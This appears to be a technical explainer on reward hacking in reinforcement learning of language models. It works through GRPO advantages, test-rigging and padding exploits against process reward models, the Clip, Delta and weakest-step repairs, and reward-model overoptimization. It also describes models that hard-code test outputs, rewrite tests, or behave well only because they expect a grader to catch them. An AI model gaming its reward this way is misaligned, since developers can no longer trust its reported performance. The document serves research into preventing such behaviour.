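# Preventing reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models while keeping training efficient

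## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods improve a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing and to imitate example answers. It suits tasks where a person or a program can judge a finished answer but nobody can specify the right words one by one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of RL on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that rewards from simple correctness checks could substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

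The reward only approximates what the developers want. Unit tests check a program on a handful of inputs, and a preference score predicts what a human rater would like. With enough training, a model can learn to earn a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training a model very little limits hacking but also limits improvement, so the practical problem is to prevent hacking while keeping training fast and stable.

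### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and Yang and colleagues treat each token as a decision. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the old state to form the new one. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. Adding a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is usually zero until the text ends, when the model receives a single score for the whole attempt.

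One pass through the loop has five steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used GRPO algorithm, gives realistic settings for them.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts. DeepSeekMath had about 144,000 mathematics questions to draw from.
2. The policy writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each prompt: 64 per question in DeepSeekMath.
3. A grader gives each rollout a reward.
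4. The program converts the reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout scored than some baseline.
5. An update to the model's weights makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The changed model then goes back to step 1.

This loop raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

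The grader is usually one of two kinds. It can be a reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs in place of a human, or it can be a rule or program that produces a verifiable reward. Such a program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code in a sandbox against test cases. RL from human feedback (RLHF) and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) use much the same training loop. Wolfe points out in *GRPO++* that the main difference between them is the choice of grader.

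### From reward to update

Training tries to maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with those weights, $\tau$ for a rollout and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The obstacle is that a test suite has no slope. There is no way to calculate how a pass or a fail would change if one weight moved slightly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the gradient of $J$ is itself an average over rollouts, and sampling can estimate it. The probability of a rollout is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The result is the policy gradient:

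$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the state before it and $A_t$ is the advantage. For each token the model wrote, the formula takes the change in the weights that would make that token more likely, multiplies it by the advantage, and adds up the results. The simplest advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The grader affects the result only through $A_t$, and the formula has no term for how a rollout earned its score.

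Writing rollouts is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the policy that wrote the batch. The importance ratio measures the difference for each token:

$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that produced the rollouts. The ratio is 1 at the first step. If a token's probability has since risen from 0.10 to 0.12, its ratio is 1.2.

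Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the mismatch, but unrestrained steps on the same data can wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the usual safeguard. Their algorithm, PPO, maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

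The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ by $1-\varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ by $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, typically 0.2. Because of the minimum, the limit bites only where the policy has already moved far enough in the direction that the advantage favours:

| | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ | Ratio in between | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ |
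|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | update raises the token's probability | update raises it | no gradient |
| Negative advantage | no gradient | update lowers the token's probability | update lowers it |

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with no limit averaged −0.39 because its policy ended up far worse than random on one task. The policies were networks with only two layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence about language models, but language model training uses almost the same clipping rule.

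PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward to come and is typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it and compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

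where std is the standard deviation, and every token in the rollout receives this same number. The full objective is the average, over all prompts and all rollouts in each group, of

$$\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\left[\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right],$$

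with $L_i$ the length of the $i$-th rollout in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ the importance ratio of its $t$-th token.

The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the current policy writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy from before RL. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows large when the policy favours text that is very unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; DeepSeekMath used 0.04. Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping uses the importance ratio, which compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed model and so responds to the total change from that model. RLHF with PPO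 usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly in the objective. Many developers of reasoning models omit it because, as Wolfe explains, learning to reason at length may change a model a great deal.

### One cheat among eight rollouts

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a hard coding task. Seven are real attempts at the task that fail the tests and get a reward of 0. The eighth is code that checks for the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, so it gets a reward of 1 without solving the task.

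The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. Seven rewards lie 0.125 below the mean and one lies 0.875 above it, so the variance is $(7 \times 0.125^2 + 0.875^2)/8 \approx 0.109$ and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The cheat gets an advantage of $0.875/0.33 \approx +2.65$, and each failure gets about −0.38. These figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35. Every token of the cheating rollout receives the +2.65, including the harmless import lines, and the update makes the seven honest attempts less likely, including any that were nearly right.

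On an easier task where four of eight rollouts pass, each pass earns an advantage of only +1. A cheat is therefore reinforced most strongly when it is rare and no other rollout passes. Lambert traces this to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages on prompts where almost all rollouts score alike. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division and would give the cheat an advantage of +0.875. But an honest solution in the eighth rollout would have received the same advantage as the cheat, so omitting the division also weakens learning from prompts where only one rollout in eight finds an honest solution. Such prompts can be among the most useful for training.

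Without the cheat, all eight rewards would be 0, every advantage would be 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in RL training, lists groups in which all rollouts fail or all pass as a cause of stalled runs. Once the policy cheats in all eight rollouts, every reward is 1, every advantage is again 0, and training on this task no longer moves the policy back towards honest code.

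Clipping slows this process but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the cheat's first token starts with a probability of 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its own gradient disappears once the probability passes 0.012, but the next batch starts from 0.012. If each batch contained the cheat and raised that probability by the full 20%, it would pass one half after 22 batches.

### Hacking, seeking and collapse

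Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing the task as the designers intended. The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

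*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives a stricter definition. It distinguishes the proxy reward, which training uses, from the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to poor true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless as a guide. However, a training run visits only some of these policies, and the paper also shows that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, so a proxy could still be safe in a particular run.

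Policies can also exploit programs that check answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a verifier which looks only at the outcome cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification. In coding tasks, the policy may even rewrite the tests. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) defines two quantities for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$: $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the response is correct, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts it. A verifier that accepts every correct response may still accept some incorrect ones, and training can exploit these leaks, where $r = 1$ and $c = 0$. When a trick fails on a prompt, its reward falls below the baseline and the update makes it less likely, so training tends to suppress tricks that work on few prompts and amplify those that work on many.

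The sign of reward hacking is that training reward rises while true reward stalls or falls. Researchers can see this only if they measure the true reward without training on it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained on a hackable reward while the researchers kept the true one for evaluation. Some models turned to the exploit when their true reward stopped rising, and others gave up correct solutions they had already been producing. Hacking took off sooner when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the examples that a model imitated before RL than when they made up 5%. This fits the arithmetic of the eight rollouts, since an update can reinforce a hack only if the policy writes one.

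*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without seeking it, for example by skipping difficult tests out of a narrow habit, with no thought of a grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that seeks reward without hacking. It notices that it could hard-code the answers to the tests, reasons that some grader would probably catch it, and writes proper code. The model behaves as its designers wanted, but its behaviour depends on its guess about supervision. A measure that stops reward hacking may therefore leave reward seeking unchanged.

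A collapse is a breakdown of learning in which both curves usually go down. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) counts a run as collapsed at a given step if the reward falls below half its value at that step within the next 50 steps and stays there for at least 10. In that paper's runs, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began. Entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th possible next token. When it is high, the model spreads probability over many tokens, and at the extreme it writes gibberish. Entropy can also fall during a collapse. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which it dropped from 0.4 to below 0.05, until the model produced identical answers. Collapse also depends partly on chance. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small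 Gemma 4 model lost all its training accuracy and its reward for correct formatting, with a spike in the gradient, but a second run with the same seeds did not collapse.

The literature does not distinguish "collapse" from "reward hacking". *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports on models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. At first they matched models trained on real solutions, and sometimes beat them. Then agreement kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell, and even the most stable settings had degraded by about step 1,000. The paper calls this both collapse and reward hacking. It is reward hacking because the reward rose as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the run was healthy.

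### Efficiency and stability

Efficiency here means the improvement in true performance for a given amount of resources. Measuring it by training reward instead would make a successful hack look like very efficient learning. The resources can be counted in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), rollouts or updates, and a change that saves one can waste another. Taking four gradient steps on a batch instead of one gets more out of each rollout, but the later steps use data generated by an earlier version of the policy. Generating extra rollouts and keeping only the informative ones makes each update more effective but uses more GPU-hours.

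A training run is stable if it keeps improving without sudden losses of reward or runaway gradients, and if repeating it with a different random seed gives roughly the same result. Wolfe recommends monitoring the reward, entropy, response length and score on held-out problems. Of these, only the held-out score provides direct evidence about hacking, and even that fails if its grader can be exploited in the same way as the training grader.

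Unstable training wastes computing time. Lambert reproduces the accounts of the team that built Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. The team later continued its best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the last few runs. A safeguard that slows each run somewhat may still save computing time overall if it prevents a restart.

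### Where a developer can intervene

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods in one common form with three components: the source of the data, the reward function, and the algorithm that uses both to determine how strongly the update pushes each token's probability up or down. A developer can act against hacking through each component. They can choose which prompts and rollouts reach the update, redesign the reward so that the exploit no longer earns a high reward, or adjust the size of the update through the clipping limits, the KL penalty or the learning rate.

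"Clipping" refers to two different operations. Update clipping, used in PPO and GRPO, ignores a token's gradient once its importance ratio has moved past a limit, whatever the reward was. Reward clipping caps the reward itself. Neither would have changed the direction of learning in the eight-rollout group. A cap at 1 leaves a reward of 1 unchanged, and GRPO would have given the cheating rollout the same +2.65 even for a reward of 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. A cap matters when the score has no upper limit, as with many reward models, and some outputs can raise it further than others.

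"Filtering" is just as ambiguous. Filtering for useful signal removes prompts that provide none, such as those where all rollouts pass or all fail, to make training more efficient. Filtering out hacks, or screening, removes rollouts that a monitor (a classifier, a probe of the model's internal activity or another language model) has flagged as cheating. The two can conflict. A filter for useful signal would keep the eight-rollout group, since its rewards are mixed and the task is hard, but screening would remove the one rollout that made the rewards mixed. If screening happens before the program computes the advantages, the seven remaining rewards are all zero and the group has no effect on the model. If it happens afterwards, the seven rollouts that failed without cheating keep their advantages of −0.38 each, which were calculated using the cheating rollout's reward.

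## Rewarding each reasoning step: how models padded their solutions, and two repairs

A reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which step of a solution went wrong. A process reward model is a network that reads a solution up to a given step and outputs a score, here between 0 and 1, for whether the reasoning is sound so far. By 2024 researchers were already using such scores to pick the best of many finished answers. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried them as a training reward, hoping that feedback on each step would help a model learn more than feedback on the final answer alone.

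They used PPO to train six models from the open Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. Leaving aside a KL penalty, each solution earned

$$R = 5C + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $K$ is the number of steps and $r_k$ is the reward for step $k$. In the simplest version $r_k$ was just the process reward model's score, written $s_k$ below.

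The scores came from automatic labels. A 7B model wrote 16 solutions to each question, then eight continuations from every step. A step counted as correct if at least one of the eight reached the right answer. This label shows whether the problem is still solvable after the step, not whether the step helped, so an empty remark can count as correct.

### The padding exploit

When Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained with raw step scores added to its reward, its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.90% to 11.16% in one epoch (one pass through the training questions). Its solutions also grew longer, and the number of steps increased sharply. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" without doing either, and these scored 0.98 and 0.93. It then wrote single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole output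 had a return of 146.42, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

Gao and colleagues compared several rewards on this model. Greedy accuracy is measured on answers where the model always picks its most probable next token, and sampled accuracy on answers where it draws each token at random according to its probabilities.

| Reward used in training | Greedy, MATH (%) | Sampled, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
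| None (base model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + raw step scores, 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correctness + standardised step scores, 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Correctness + standardised step scores, 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

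Standardising the scores, as DeepSeekMath had done, only delayed the collapse. The researchers also tried an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is right. Training with it ended at 30.57%, level with rewarding correctness alone, probably because the answer could already be checked exactly.

### Clip and Delta

Each step score was already bounded, but the sum was not, because the model chose how many steps to write. Both repairs bound the sum. The first, Clip, picks a threshold $\eta$ and sets

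$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

A step that scores above the threshold receives zero reward, and a step below it receives a negative reward. The subtraction is essential because a plain cap, $\min(s_k, \eta)$, would still give a small reward for every extra step.

The second repair, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores and drops the score of the last step, where the correctness reward takes over:

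$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

Added up over a solution of at least two steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_1.$$

The process reward for the whole solution is the score of its first step, however many steps follow. Later scores still matter to training because PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. For step $k$, the same cancellation reduces those rewards to $s_k$. Each step except the last therefore gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps.

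Potential-based shaping, an older technique, also adds differences that cancel, but it subtracts the earlier value from the later one. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that this is safe because what remains after cancelling depends only on what happened before an action, so the best action stays the same. With Delta, what remains is $s_k$, which depends on the step just written. The guarantee therefore no longer holds, but the reward provides a signal about the quality of that step. At the weights used here, a better step score could outweigh a drop of at most 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

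### A worked example

For example, one solution might have five good steps that score 0.9 each, and a second might add a hundred padding steps that score 0.15 each. The Clip threshold in this example is 0.5.

| Process reward | Five good steps | With 100 padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Clip | 0 | −35 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the raw sum, the padded solution scores higher than the short one even if the padding makes its answer wrong. It earns 19.5, while the short solution earns 9.5, which is 4.5 plus 5 for being correct. Thirty-four padding steps are enough to earn more than a correct answer does.

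Clip subtracts 0.35 for each padding step. Under Delta, the first four steps each earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the fifth earns 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and the hundred padding steps earn 0.15 between them, so the total is again 0.9. A model that has finished its fifth step can still earn 0.15 by continuing instead of stopping, although this amount no longer grows with the padding. Applying Clip first and then Delta removes this incentive, because every padding step but the last then gets a credit of −0.35. The total is 0 for both solutions.

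### Why charging for length did not work

A fixed penalty for each step can't remove every incentive to pad without also discouraging honest reasoning. With a penalty of 0.1, a padding step that scores 0.15 still adds 0.05 to the total reward. A penalty of 0.2 prevents this, but the model can still gain reward by repeating a sound step that scores 0.9. Preventing that too would require a penalty above 0.9, and then honest reasoning would also reduce the total reward.

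Length normalisation divides the total reward by the number of steps, so a solution earns its average step score. This deals with low-scoring padding, which would lower the average in the example from 0.9 to about 0.19. It fails when the padding scores above the average. If four steps score 0.8 and the last scores 0.95, the average is 0.83, and repeating the last step twenty times raises it to about 0.93.

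Gao and colleagues tested both remedies on correct solutions that they had padded themselves. The length penalty still gave higher returns to versions with added nonsense or a repeated middle step than to the originals. With enough copies of the last sentence, both the penalty and the normalisation gave the padded version a higher return.

A later training run supports this. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added the average step score to a correctness reward under GRPO. The model learned to write verbose, repetitive steps, and its responses grew uncontrollably. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when trained on correctness alone, and a 3B Llama model averaged 15.7%, compared with 23.6%.

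### What the repairs were worth

Clip and Delta removed the exploit and kept training stable for five epochs, but they did much less to improve the models' mathematics. In the ablation, the two together beat rewarding correctness alone by 0.86 points in greedy accuracy, while Clip by itself scored slightly below that baseline. Across all six models, the greedy difference on MATH ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. These figures come without a spread over random seeds, and differences this small could easily be noise. The sampled scores are more encouraging, since they rose on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

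The extra reward required more computation to generate labels, with eight continuations for every step, to train the process reward model, and to run it on every rollout. The training runs themselves took about 256 GPU-hours for a 1.5B model and 1,280 for a 7B one.

A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model did the checking. Retraining that model to counter the hacking would have taken more computation and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but chose rule-based rewards for training on reasoning tasks.

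### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

One argument in favour of process rewards survived this. When researchers use step scores to choose among finished answers, they often judge each answer by its lowest score, since one wrong step can sink a proof. RL adds the scores up instead. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the adding up for the hacking and trained on the minimum. In their method, called PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get none. They implemented this by reweighting the scores:

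$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\, s_i.$$

With a small temperature $T$ (they used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. In the worked example, padding would cut the reward from 0.9 to about 0.15.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the summed version collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average over five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The minimum version reached 49.3% without using any correct answers, compared with 48.3% for a correctness reward. Runs with process rewards also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems. Gao and colleagues had hoped for this speed-up, but the step count excludes the compute needed to run a second 7B model on every rollout.

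When the reward came only from step scores, the model began reward hacking at around training step 270, answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A short pleasantry contains no error, and the process reward model's score did not account for the missing solution. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so the 49.3% comes from a model that further training would have ruined.

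They fixed this by supplying correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems, which kept the run stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the gain over the correctness reward came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average gain was only about 0.6 points. The other two base models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points over the correctness reward, and their gains didn't depend on AMC23.

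In another run, with the process rewards doubled, some long and highly repetitive solutions passed the verifier because they ended in the right answer. Training still collapsed within five updates of their first appearance.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested the weakest-step rule without a correctness reward. They first searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised scores from 0.24 to 0.95 on Skywork-1.5B, a small process reward model, but failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, where they scored each solution by its weakest step. They then trained a 1.5B policy with GRPO on problems from AIME, a hard school competition. The reward from the Qwen model reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and stop.

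When the reward was Skywork's score for the last step, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward passed 0.8 while accuracy on AIME peaked at 3–4%. After another model reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so style accounted for much of what the policy had learned. Low accuracy alone would prove little, because AIME is far too hard for a 1.5B model, but that difficulty doesn't easily explain the one-sentence answer. The reward favors writing too much if it is the sum of the step scores and writing almost nothing if it is their minimum.

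Process reward models have become better at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, Cheng and colleagues' model scored 57.5 in 2025. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.2 for a 4B model that writes out its reasoning before labeling the steps. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the weakest-step principle to train process reward models from final answers alone, without expensive step labels. Neither result shows how reliable a better model would be as a training reward, because a benchmark of fixed solutions doesn't test it against a policy that is learning to exploit its mistakes.

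### Using step scores without paying for them

Ye and colleagues kept the process reward model but used its scores only to choose which rollouts to train on. Their method, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and separates the correct from the incorrect. It keeps the correct ones with the highest average step scores, discarding any with a single step or too many. It chooses among the incorrect ones either at random or by lowest score. The update then uses only the correctness reward. A wrong answer can no longer gain reward through padding. Padding might still help a correct answer be selected, which is presumably why PROF limits the number of steps.

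On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PROF averaged 51.7%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO and 47.3% for the blended reward. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, as judged by another language model, fell from 8% to 6%. PROF uses more computation per update because it discards rollouts, but it still did better when the researchers matched the estimated computation. On the Llama model, filtering only the correct rollouts helped, while filtering both correct and incorrect rollouts by score did slightly worse than plain GRPO.

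Another option is to measure progress instead of predicting it. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) estimates the model's accuracy from each point in a solution and rewards each step by how much it changes that accuracy. Padding receives no reward because it leaves the accuracy unchanged. Most real steps also leave it unchanged, so the method gives earlier steps a discounted share of later gains. Padding placed just before a large gain could therefore still receive some reward. According to *SHAPE* (2026), the field has increasingly moved from learned process reward models to rule-based estimates of this kind.

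The padding exploit has since appeared in agents that use tools over many rounds. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model trained on video editing kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. Fading out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. Compared with using outcome rewards alone, this barely changed the average score on three of the task types (0.568 versus 0.559), but on a fourth it increased the improvement over the untrained model from 0.050 to 0.141.

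Step rewards may help more in such long tasks, if a program can check them. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trained a 9B model on software tasks with verifiable rewards at several levels. The model passed the best outcome-only checkpoint within 10 training steps and kept improving through all 30, while the outcome-only run peaked around step 15 and had fallen back near its starting level by step 20. However, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards can suffice for long agent tasks if developers fix other causes of stalled training, such as groups of rollouts that all fail or all succeed.

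## Learned preference scores: bounded rewards against limits on drift

A program could check the answers to the mathematics problems in the previous section, but it cannot check whether advice, a summary or a talk outline is correct. For these tasks, developers train a reward model on human comparisons and train the policy to maximise the model's score. Without a correctness reward, they can reduce reward hacking by changing how the score is converted into a reward or by restricting how the policy changes during training.

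### How comparisons become a score

An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $R(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

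$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\left(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. For each comparison, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point.

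This loss puts no upper limit on the score. The training responses also usually come from the policy before RL, so the reward model learns to rank ordinary text and later has to score whatever the policy produces during RL.

### Why true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimises hard against such a score. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the annotators and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2B policy against each proxy with PPO and no KL penalty. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$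 is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty).

The slope is zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score peaks with a gain of $\beta d^*$. The gain falls back to zero when $d$ reaches $e \approx 2.7$ times $d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with a larger reward model. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports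 that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton discuss several causes, including noise in the proxy. Choosing responses for their high scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, and if the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of each gain in the proxy score is real. This simple kind of noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

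They also tested a simpler method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the method chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so results for a single question are much noisier than the average curve.

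### A ceiling on the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming the score before PPO uses it, and proposed two principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make returns hard for the value model to predict and lead to erratic updates. It should also grow quickly at first and then level off gradually, so that the policy learns fast from low scores and gains little by pushing high ones further. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses $M$ responses from the reference model as a yardstick:

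$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the score of the policy's response and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ the score of the $m$-th reference response. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. With one reference response, the reward grows like this:

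| Lead over the reference response | PAR reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0016 |

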